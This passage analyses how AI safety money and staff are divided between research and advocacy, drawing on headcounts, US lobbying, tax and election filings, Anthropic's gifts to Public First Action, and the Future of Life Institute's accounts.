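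Job titles are a rough guide to what people do. One former CAIP employee wrote reports that the group handed to congressional staff at its briefings. A policy analyst in that position would count as a researcher, although the reports were part of a lobbying effort. Because there are so few advocates, reclassifying ten people from research to advocacy would cut the ratio of researchers to advocates from 3.6 to 2.9.

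### Testing the ratio

Green-Lowe excluded CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and this raises the ratio of researchers to advocates. He also excluded Epoch AI's 22 staff because most of its work predicts trends in AI rather than analysing how to govern it, and this lowers the ratio. The table shows the ratio recalculated with his own numbers.

| Version | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
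|---|---|---|---|
| As he published it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| CAIP's ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Epoch's 22 staff added as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Both groups added | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Researchers do some advocacy | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Two British research groups added | 246.5 | 55.75 | 4.4 |

The first CAIP row overstates the number of advocates, since some of the ten wrote reports. If five of the ten were researchers, the ratio would be 3.4.

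The row for researchers who do some advocacy uses Green-Lowe's own concession, which supposes that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a full-time advocate. That removes about 20 researchers and adds about 10 advocates. He thinks the assumption is somewhat generous, because part-time advocates get less practice, can't justify costly tools such as databases of congressional contacts, and often mistake publishing a paper for reaching an official. For the two sides to be equal, researchers would have to spend 36% of their time on advocacy and do it as well as full-time advocates.

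The British groups are GovAI, with 32 research FTEs by his count, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, with 12. He left them out because he sorted people by where their institution is based. However, he thought much British research applied to US policy, and he knew of no British effort of similar size to lobby Congress.

He was confident that the true ratio of researchers to advocates was between 3 and 4. The test results are mostly consistent with that range, though the tests can't detect errors in the list itself. Researchers far outnumber advocates in all of them.

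### A wider count from later in 2025

The nearest thing to an independent check is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which is global and includes technical staff. It estimates that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many staff each had.

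His non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. He labels nine of them, with 79 FTEs, as advocacy, so there are 5.2 other staff for every advocate. But the table includes 85 people at three government bodies, the largest of which is the European AI Office, and 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Philanthropy doesn't pay for any of these people, and without them the ratio is 305 to 79, or 3.9 to 1.

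McAleese's table agrees with Green-Lowe partly by luck. It omits several American groups that lobby, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has the biggest team working on the issue, according to the former CAIP employee. It also omits RAND, whose AI policy staff would add to the research side. The table gives each organisation a single label, so Encode counts as governance even though it lobbies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most powerful AI systems.

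His growth rates are even less reliable. He estimates that non-technical staff have grown by about 30% a year and technical staff by 21%, but he assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. The rates therefore depend more on when organisations started than on when they hired. Part of the rise since 2022 also comes from his adding groups he had previously missed.

No later count seems to have replaced these two. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, still gives a ratio of 3.6 to 1 for the United States.

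### From people to money

A headcount avoids several problems with grant lists. A three-year award doesn't inflate the count for a single year, and it doesn't count anyone twice because their salary passed through two funders. It also includes staff whose employers take money from private donors or keep their grants off public lists. Where a think tank received unrestricted support, job titles give some idea of how it used the money.

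Most of what a headcount misses is advocacy. An advertising campaign may cost more than the salaries of the people who run it, and groups can hire outside lobbying firms whose staff aren't on any advocacy group's team page. A headcount also leaves out volunteers, who supply much of the effort in grassroots activism. PauseAI's American branch has more than 15 local groups.

Estimating spending from the headcount requires assumptions about pay. If everyone earns $100,000 and other costs double this, the rule of thumb McAleese used for company safety teams, each FTE costs $200,000. Researchers then cost 202.5 × $200,000 = $40.5m a year and advocates 55.75 × $200,000 = $11.2m, so advocates get 22% of the money, the same as their share of the headcount. If advocates earn $150,000 and researchers $100,000, the advocacy share is 29%; if those salaries are reversed, it is 16%. With equal pay, adding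 $5m for advertising to the advocates' total raises their share from 22% to 29%.

These shares are far above most estimates for the whole field because Green-Lowe left out technical research. Adding McAleese's 604 technical FTEs at $200,000 each brings the total to $172m and cuts the advocacy share to about 6%. That is a little too low for a worldwide estimate because it includes technical staff worldwide but only advocates working on US policy. The former CAIP employee similarly guessed that the field has 13 researchers of all kinds for every advocate, or 7% advocates.

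He also tried to estimate the money directly. From publicly listed grants, he judged that less than 2% went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) organisations do. Allowing for unlisted gifts, he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. His central estimate was $20m a year, or 2.5% of roughly $800m in total spending. He got the 2.5% from an unnamed person who knew the funders. He put total spending between $400m and $2bn, so 2.5% would be between $10m and $50m. The $11.2m from the headcount is near the bottom of that range.

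### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP ran out of money and closed later in 2025. It had campaigned for about two years for a licensing system under which independent auditors would evaluate the most advanced AI models, and also promoted smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills. The former employee says nobody really knows what impact it had.

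Green-Lowe blames a shortage of political experience among grantmakers. His former colleague at first held a similar view, that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed his mind after talking to people who knew them. He concluded that most funders would pay for advocacy only if it met a very high standard, because a clumsy advocate can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. CAIP itself also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left early.

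SFF had supported CAIP, and other advocacy groups have started and grown with no public sign of money trouble, so the closure is weak evidence that funders avoid advocacy as such. The closure doesn't change the published ratio, because Green-Lowe had already left his staff out, but it makes the 3.1 to 1 version out of date.

### Should advocates outnumber researchers?

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio is backwards. In his view, the way to reduce the risk is to change AI companies' incentives, which only governments can reliably do. Advocates try to influence governments directly, while researchers help by making advocates more effective. He writes that a building crew of a thousand can use a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two, both people should be putting up walls.

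He ranks work by its distance from a change in the law. Passing a law is level 0, persuading politicians is level 1, and drafting bills or running polls is level 2. Comments on existing proposals are level 3, and general theory is level 4. He wants most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10% to 20% at level 2, but thinks most current research is at levels 3 and 4. He also argues that lawmakers need basic facts more than new ideas. In December 2024 he met with people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers.

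A simple model supports his argument. If each advocate does one unit of work and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective, his 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers produce 55.75 × (1 + 2.025) = 169 units. The same people could produce at most 179 × 1.79 = 321 units, with 179 advocates and 79 researchers. In this model, the best number of advocates is half the total headcount plus 1 ÷ (2r), where r is the gain from each researcher, so advocates should outnumber researchers however useful research is.

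Green-Lowe's conclusion assumes that only the advocates on his list use the research, but officials, journalists, company staff and foreign campaigners may use it too. If about 250 such people did work as valuable as an advocate's and benefited as much from research, the split he found would be the best one. He would reply that few of them read the papers, and that the papers seldom recommend actions to anyone in particular. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them read the papers, so his case for reversing the ratio rests on his impression of the literature.

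Some critics doubt that the research is finished. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical work that AI regulation needs, calls for targeted research to implement existing proposals, because badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could fail to make products safe while burdening researchers and protecting large companies from competition. This is a good reason not to cut research across the board, but it supports the kind of work Green-Lowe places at levels 2 and 3 more than it supports general theory.

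He also rejects Muehlhauser's earlier worry, raised at Open Philanthropy, that nobody can tell good AI policies from harmful ones. In 2023, Muehlhauser himself named some policies that he tentatively thought would help. Green-Lowe says that anyone still undecided in 2025 should name a specific cost that outweighs the benefits. CAIP estimated that its own strict proposal would cost industry about $1bn a year, less than 1% of revenue. That addresses the objection about expense, but the estimate comes from the proposal's advocates and needs outside checking. It also doesn't cover the risk that a law has the wrong effect.

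Another reply is that researchers and advocates cannot easily swap jobs. A commenter on the sequence pointed out that few people have the talents for both AI research and political persuasion. The commenter added that many people think a cheap technical solution, which companies would adopt willingly, is more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. The commenter found neither that argument nor Green-Lowe's conclusive, and wanted time and money to go to both approaches. Trained advocates are in short supply. The former CAIP employee counted more than ten fellowships that train researchers and none that leads directly into advocacy, and most advocates already have ten or more years of experience. Funders who want a more even ratio may therefore be unable to get one quickly.

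The head of CeSIA, who says he has a stake in the question, would like the US to have one advocate per researcher, or even three. On Green-Lowe's numbers, a one-to-one ratio would mean moving 73 researchers into advocacy, and three advocates per researcher would mean moving 138, about two-thirds of all the researchers. But in the same post he says he uses one piece of technical research, on AI models that misbehave in tests, in every presentation to policymakers. He also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that policymakers need many conversations, but the result could equally mean that each extra advocate achieves little.

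## Lobbying and election money in public filings

Staff counts leave out what groups pay to outside lobbying firms, advertisers and election committees. US law requires disclosure of some of this spending. Lobbyists report to Congress every quarter, nonprofits publish yearly tax returns, and election committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These records cover different kinds of spending on different timetables, and the same spending can appear in several of them or in none.

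### Quarterly lobbying reports

An organisation that employs its own federal lobbyists reports what it spent on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, stating its income from that client. The reports come out quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for AI safeguards, filed its report for the third quarter of 2024 with the U.S. Senate (2024) on 17 October, 17 days after the quarter ended. It reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses.

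That sum is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers list the issues they lobbied on but don't divide the money among them. This hardly matters for a group that works only on AI, but a company that lobbies on taxes, trade and AI reports one total for all three. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025, most of them for companies, but that count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once.

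The reports don't show who paid for the lobbying. They also leave out advertisements that urge voters to call Congress and any lobbying of state governments, so Encode's support for SB 53 in California would not appear.

Money paid to hired firms can be counted twice. According to Legis1, a political data service, ARI has hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. ARI's total should already include the firm's fees, so adding the firm's income to ARI's expenses would double count them.

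### Tax returns

Most US nonprofits report their income and spending each year on Form 990. Those that lobby or take part in elections attach Schedule C. Charities give the most detail on this schedule because they have to show that they stayed within their lobbying limits. 501(c)(4) groups lobby the most, but they have no such limit and disclose much less there.

Tax returns also appear late, since a group whose year ends in December can, with an extension, file as late as the following November. The latest full-year figures for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), are therefore for 2024, when it took in $3.58m and spent $2.39m, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax data. In 2023, when the group was new and had two employees, it took in $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. Its spending rose 17-fold in a year, but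 the public could not have seen this until well into 2025.

A tax return also shows how little of a lobbying group's budget counts as lobbying. The 2026 forum post based on a search of Coefficient Giving's grants for the word "policy" puts the Action Fund's federal lobbying in 2025 at $310,000, which is 13% of what the group spent in 2024. The rest of the budget pays for work such as policy research, workshops and conferences. SFF recommended $772,000 to the group in 2025, two and a half times its reported lobbying. Someone who classifies grants by the recipient's main business would count the whole grant as lobbying, while someone who relies on the filings could count no more than $310,000.

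The public copy of a 501(c)(4)'s tax return does not name the group's donors. If a foundation gave the money, the grant should appear in the foundation's own return. A gift from an individual may leave no public trace.

### Election reports

FEC reports are the fastest of the three and the most detailed. Before New York's primary on 23 June 2026, ARI's political committee filed a report with the FEC (2026) on 10 June, covering the period to 3 June. Committees must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but donations can take longer to appear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1m to the committee Public First in May, and the gift became public in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

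Public First is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which generally does not have to name its own. Public First belongs to a network around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The network has two more super PACs, one for each party. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5m to these committees. Public First Action's only disclosed donor was the AI company Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift in elections, so the $5.5m must have come from undisclosed donors.

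Other supporters gave directly to the committees, and the FEC lists them. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way seemed "pretty standard". The practice is legal and common, but it means estimators cannot tell whether the 501(c)(4)'s donors also fund AI safety research.

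Transfers between committees can also inflate the totals. Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the industry's side, had paid out $52.16m by 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. But $47m of this went to other committees, which then bought the advertisements. Adding its payments to theirs would count up to $47m twice.

### What the filings show for the main groups

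The table lists figures for groups that lobby or campaign on AI safety. Of the lobbying figures, only the two from the Senate come directly from filings. The $50,000 filing (U.S. Senate, 2025) is probably Encode's, because Sunny Gandhi, who submitted it, appears to be the group's head of political affairs. Public First Action's fundraising total is the group's own figure, reported by Axios in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

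| Group | Period | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | $139,139 | All spending | Cause IQ, from the tax return |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $2,394,762 | All spending | Siviq, from the tax return |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 | Federal lobbying | Forum post, not confirmed |
| ARI | July–September 2024 | $230,000 | Federal lobbying | U.S. Senate filing |
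| ARI | Not stated | $2.81m | Federal lobbying | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Policy | April–June 2025 | $74,165 | Federal lobbying | Legis1 |
| Encode (probably) | April–June 2025 | $50,000 | Federal lobbying | U.S. Senate filing |
| AI Policy Network | 2023–2026 | No confirmed figure | | |
| ControlAI | 2023–2026 | No confirmed figure | | |
| Public First Action | To 30 June 2026 | Over $80m | Money raised | Axios |

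ARI's $2.81m is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. At the 2024 rate of $230,000 a quarter, the group would need about three years to spend that much, so either the figure is a running total or ARI's lobbying spending has grown a great deal. Legis1 also lists a total of $531,720 for the Center for AI Policy over eight filings since 2024. Those filings cover at most six quarters, so they must include amendments or other paperwork, and the total may count some spending twice.

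If each group kept up its rate for a full year, ARI would report $920,000 in lobbying, the Action Fund $310,000, the Center for AI Policy about $297,000 and Encode $200,000. The total is about $1.7m a year, though the figures mix 2024 and 2025. Estimated from headcount, advocates working on US policy cost about $11m a year, and the former Center for AI Policy employee guessed $20m for direct advocacy. Registered lobbying is therefore between a twelfth and a sixth of what these groups seem to cost. The Center for AI Policy existed to lobby Congress, but if each of its ten staff cost $200,000 a year, its reported lobbying would be about 15% of its staff costs.

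The filings therefore understate advocacy spending by a wide margin. They are more useful for showing that a group lobbies at all. For example, Legis1 lists Palisade Research among the organisations lobbying on AI, which is not apparent from any grant title.

Two of the groups with no confirmed figure are nonetheless active lobbyists. The AI Policy Network is a registered lobbying body, and ControlAI, a London campaign group, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany.

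European records would not fill the gap for ControlAI. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists covers only firms that lobby ministers and the most senior officials for paying clients. It lists no amounts and leaves out organisations that use their own staff, so a group can brief MPs without appearing in it. The EU's Transparency Register is more useful. Companies and others that promote commercial interests declare their yearly lobbying costs there, though only in bands. Nonprofits that don't represent commercial interests report their total budget instead, and must name any funder who supplies more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. Such a group's entry would therefore show its main donors, whom a US 501(c)(4) can keep secret, but not its lobbying costs.

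### The 2026 midterms

By its own count, the Public First network spent more than $63m on the November 2026 midterm elections, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law. Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54m.

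A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, also campaigned against candidates it considered too friendly to the AI industry. Two summaries of the same TechCrunch report give different figures for its spending. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives just over $1m for two races together, plus $300,000 in support of another candidate, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives more than $1m for each of the two races. Either way, the total for groups that favour regulation is roughly $65m.

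These totals are provisional because the committees' post-election reports are not due until early December. The two networks' own figures add up to $117m. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts AI super PAC spending on both sides at $79m across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the $38m difference must be state races, which the tracker leaves out, and part may be staff, polling or advertising on issues rather than candidates. A comparison of the networks should use the same kind of figure for both.

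Nearly a quarter of the pro-regulation money, about $15m, went to one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan and lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8m against him. Sledge (2026) calculates from FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7m on all the primaries, including $21.3m (42%) on this race. A single race can distort a year's election spending figures as much as the CSET grant distorted a year of Open Philanthropy's.

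Election spending doesn't fit any of the five uses of money. A super PAC advertises to win votes for a candidate, so its spending is not lobbying for a measure, and its advertisements often aren't about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes AI-funded advertisements that praised candidates for defending local jobs or standing up to drug companies. Counting the $63m as advocacy is reasonable for estimating how much people spend to get AI regulated, but misleading for estimating how much the public hears about AI risk.

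The sum is about the same as everything SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and three times the former Center for AI Policy employee's estimate of a year's spending on direct advocacy. A record of AI safety giving that covers only foundation grants would omit it entirely.

### Is Anthropic's gift philanthropy?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20m in February 2026 and announced another $20m in July (Anthropic, 2026). Both gifts are for public education and policy work, and the recipient may not use them to influence elections. When Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised $80m, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only the first $20m, a quarter of the total. Adding the July gift makes Anthropic's share about $40m of $100m. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic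 supplied half of the $80m, which is doubtful because the second gift was announced after that total.

The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money could pay for the group's polling, education and policy work, freeing other donors' money for elections. If $40m of the $100m could not go to elections, about $60m could, and the network says it spent $63m on them. This suggests that most of the unrestricted money went into campaigns, though later donations and direct gifts to the super PACs make the comparison inexact.

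The argument for calling the gifts philanthropy is based on their purpose. Anthropic wants rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and in July it argued that governments should be able to block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Many AI safety donors share these aims. The company gets no share in Public First Action, and it argues that such rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

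But Anthropic sells AI models, and Public First Action works on the laws that will govern Anthropic's market. The group's aims include tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back the company's Chinese competitors. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the money-in-politics watchdog Campaign Legal Center, treats Anthropic as part of the industry. It counts more than $180m that AI companies and their backers gave to political groups before the midterms. If that total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, they make up as much as 22% of it.

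The most workable test is whether the money comes from a person or a company. By that rule, Amodei's $1m is a personal political gift, while the $40m is corporate political spending, like the $5.1m that Anthropic has spent on its own lobbyists since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The rule also fits the practice of leaving safety researchers on company payrolls out of counts of philanthropy. It is crude, because a founder's personal gift may serve the same interest as the company's. But a test based only on commercial interest would exclude donors whom everyone counts, such as Tallinn, who is reportedly one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and would benefit from a law that helped the company. Tax treatment doesn't settle the question either, since no gift to a 501(c)(4) earns a charitable deduction.

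The choice has a large effect on the advocacy share. The table takes the former Center for AI Policy employee's estimate that direct advocacy receives 2.5% of the field's money and applies it to his total of $800m and to Manifund's figures for 2026, which add up to $1,852m, much of it only planned.

| What the count includes | Share, if the total is $800m | Share, if the total is $1,852m |
|---|---|---|
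| No money from Public First Action | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's first $20m | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Both of Anthropic's gifts | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| All of the $100m or so raised | 13.3% | 7.5% |

With the smaller total, for example, the two gifts add $40m, raising advocacy from $20m to $60m out of $840m. One company's decision can therefore nearly triple advocacy's share, and including the rest of Public First Action's money nearly doubles it again. The last row includes election spending and gifts from people whose motives no one outside the group can check. An estimate of the 2026 split should state which row it uses.

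### The argument over 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) giving

The forum post that gave the $310,000 figure argues that donors have the balance wrong, because 501(c)(3) research organisations are offered more money than they can easily use while the 501(c)(4) bodies that can lobby freely are short of it. The AI industry spent over $100m on federal lobbying in 2025. The post contrasts this with the $310,000 spent by the Action Fund, which it calls the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4).

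The contrast is overstated. ARI reported $230,000 for one quarter of 2024, and at that rate it would have passed $310,000 in about four months. But if the figure of $1.7m a year for the four groups combined is roughly right, the industry still outspends them by about 60 to one.

The post says individual donors could close the gap, though they would give up the tax deduction. Like foundations, corporate matching schemes and most donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charity) can't easily support a 501(c)(4). Since 2026, the first 0.5% of a donor's income given to charity earns no deduction, so small gifts to a 501(c)(4) carry no tax disadvantage. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5m who gives $1m to a charity can deduct all but $25,000. At a tax rate of 35%, the deduction saves $975,000 × 0.35 = $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The same money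 would buy only a $658,750 gift to a 501(c)(4), so the lobbying group has to do at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The calculation doesn't cover gifts of shares, which may be how many employees of AI companies give.

A commenter replied that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than legal form. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI's American branch are all 501(c)(3) organizations that try to change policy or public opinion. He thought most such groups were also short of money, because large funders other than SFF dislike paying for advocacy on extinction risk. If so, legal form does not explain the shortage. The post's author agreed that this was the better distinction, but said the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4) groups because so many funding sources are closed to them.

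The evidence mostly supports the commenter. SFF, whose donors give as individuals, supports both MIRI, a charity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Public First Action raised over $80m as a 501(c)(4), which shows that donors will forgo the tax deduction when they want to influence an election and face a well-funded opponent. An organisation's legal form does predict who can give to it, and the rules for elections are stricter. Foreign citizens who don't live permanently in the US can't donate to campaigns there, which presumably rules out Tallinn, who is Estonian. But counting every 501(c)(3) as research would misclassify MIRI and PauseAI.

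Another comment bears on whether a lack of people or a lack of money holds advocacy back. It describes a lobbyist in Britain with five or six years' experience and good government contacts who wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous six to twelve months. One person's search is thin evidence, but it suggests that experienced advocates are less scarce than the headcount debate assumed, at least outside the US, and that groups with more money might find people to hire.

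## Public campaigns and activist groups, counted from their own accounts

Lobbying reports, election reports and grant lists leave out most of what groups spend on persuading the public about AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $5.8m on marketing and communications in 2025, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. Nearly all of FLI's income that year came from a foundation whose board includes FLI's executive director, so the grant lists published by the field's main funders don't cover that money.

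Other campaigners depend on gifts from individuals, who have no duty to publish them. The Future of Life Institute has received more than 1,800 donations, according to its *Finances*, but most were evidently small. The institute put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000.

Tax returns contain little information about the smallest groups. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a US nonprofit with income under $50,000 only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard, and one with income under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 files a shorter form. A new protest group could therefore run for some time without publishing a budget.

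Groups also help each other without exchanging money. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes how the institute used its press contacts to place articles and interviews for partners such as Encode and ControlAI. The three groups then worked with the National Organization for Women on a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). This help never appears as a grant, and adding up the groups' budgets can count a joint campaign twice.

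### The cryptocurrency gift of 2021

FLI is rich because of Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its tax returns show $670.5m in contributions in 2021, up from $0.5m the year before. Buterin gave $665m of that, a gift that McAleese left out of his tally.

McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes a $25m cryptocurrency donation to FLI under "Other". A separate gift of that size is inconsistent with FLI's tax returns, which show that contributions exceeded Buterin's $665m gift by only $5.5m in 2021 and were below $25m in every other year up to 2024. The $25m is probably part of Buterin's gift, or an allowance for it.

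The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had less to spend than the $665m its gift was originally worth. It lost $123.6m selling assets in 2021 and another $150.8m on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. These losses came to $274m, or 41% of the gift's original value. FLI also made $372.7m in grants in 2022 and ended that year with $11.6m.

Much of that $372.7m seems to have gone to FLI's own sister organisations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site that collects data on grantmakers, lists $162.6m to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0m to set up the Future of Life Foundation. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure and Lightcone Commons.) Kindora dates both grants to 2025. That must be wrong for the first, because FLI's grants that year totalled $26.7m. It is probably wrong for the second too, because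 that grant would leave only $1.7m for everyone else, and the eight grants on FLI's public list for 2025 add up to $7.1m. If the amounts are right, FLI probably made both grants in 2022, the only year since the gift in which it gave away enough to cover them, and they made up about half of that year's total.

The Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2m in 2025, and all other donors together gave about $37,000. In 2024 FLI received $21.1m in contributions, all but about $87,000 of it as donated investments. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which it uses to cover its deficits.

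The same money can therefore enter a database three times, as a $665m gift in 2021, as grants to sister organisations in 2022 and as FLI's income in 2025. Counting donations would put nearly all of it in 2021, when FLI had barely started to use it. Spending, excluding transfers between related bodies, was $16m to $46m a year from 2023 to 2025, and is a better guide to how the money was used.

FLI's tax returns show only $2.1m in contributions for 2015, the year of Musk's $10m gift, and the cumulative total did not reach $10m until 2018. Either Musk paid in stages or some of the money reached researchers by another route.

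### What FLI spends on its own work

The table combines FLI's accounts for four years. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*.

| $m | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 372.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | 5.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Of which marketing and communications | not given | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
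| Management | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold from 2023 to 2025, rising from 16% to 33% of FLI's own programme spending. The increase is less visible in FLI's total budget, where the share rose from 6% to 13%, because grants nearly tripled over the same period.

The split between FLI's grants and its own programmes depends partly on bookkeeping. An earlier version of its 2023 accounts listed $9.86m in grants, while the audited version lists $9.20m. The $0.66m difference exactly matches the "contracts and awards" that the audited version lists under FLI's own programmes. The 2022 column may still count such spending as grants.

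FLI's accounts have no separate line for policy. Its four teams work on policy, futures (scenarios and storytelling about where technology could lead), communications and grantmaking. In 2025 their staff, lawyers, contractors and travel cost $11.8m, not counting marketing. If the teams shared that equally, each would have used about $3.0m, and communications would have cost $8.7m including marketing. The equal split is an assumption, and the true cost of communications could be anywhere from $5.8m to well above $8.7m.

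Even with better accounts, some spending would be hard to classify. FLI's AI Safety Index, launched in 2024, had a panel of independent experts grade six AI companies on their safety practices. The index is governance research, but it also brought press attention, which FLI welcomed as a step towards holding companies to account. Some of FLI's money also goes to subjects outside AI safety as most funders define it, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons, which it promoted at conferences in Sierra Leone and Vienna in 2024.

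FLI's largest known campaign, Protect What's Human, began in 2026. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Local coverage by Cardinal & Pine (2026) omitted the "up to" and described an $8m campaign, with $1.2m for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina. If the other four states got the same amount, the total would be $6m, more than FLI spent on all its marketing in 2025.

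The campaign asks for federal and state safety rules, so many people would call it lobbying. If FLI uses the IRS formula, which caps its lobbying at $1m, most of an $8m campaign would have to avoid urging the public to back a specific bill, or a sister organisation would have to pay for it. The spending of one sister organisation, Future of Life Action and Research, does not appear in FLI's accounts.

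### A funder or a campaigner?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears in the field's records mainly as a funder, and grants made up 58% of its spending in 2025. Its grants used to go mostly to research. Sixteen grants in its 2023 report total $8.6m, of which $4.6m (54%) went to technical work at the Alignment Research Center, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, Ought and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The only grant whose description mentions messaging was $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, for policy work and to make the messages of groups concerned with extinction risk more consistent.

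The list for 2025 looks very different. Its two largest grants, $2.3m to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95m to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, are general support for groups that combine research with influencing policy. The third is $1m to HITRECORD, the media company. None of the eight grants is plainly for technical research. But the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes the list as "some" of the year's institutional grants, and its $7.1m total is about a quarter of the $26.7m in the accounts. FLI made many of the other grants through calls for proposals, and some of those may have paid for technical work.

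Other evidence suggests a move away from research. By November 2026 FLI had paused its AI safety PhD fellowship while it reassessed the programme, according to Manifund, and its only open grant programme was the Digital Media Accelerator for online creators.

The classification of FLI's spending affects the advocacy share for the whole field. The table below starts from the $566m that the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025, which excludes FLI. It assumes that 2.5% of that money, or $14.2m, went to advocacy, based on the former Center for AI Policy employee's estimate for direct advocacy. The lower figures for FLI count only HITRECORD and the marketing line. The higher figures count everything FLI spent on its own programmes and every grant that could be for public communication.

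| How FLI is treated | Added to total, $m | Added to advocacy, $m | Advocacy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Funder, eight listed grants | 7.1 | 1.0 to 2.7 | 2.6% to 2.9% |
| Campaigner, own programmes | 17.6 | 5.8 to 17.6 | 3.4% to 5.4% |
| Both, with all its grants | 44.3 | 6.8 to 20.3 | 3.4% to 5.6% |

Advocacy's share could double if FLI is counted as a campaigner, but barely changes if it is counted only as a funder. The upper estimate is too high because it includes the treaty conferences and policy research, and the lower one is too low because it leaves out the cost of FLI's communications staff. The last row also counts none of the $19.6m of unlisted grants as advocacy. If a quarter of that money went to advocacy, the lower figure would rise from 3.4% to 4.2%.

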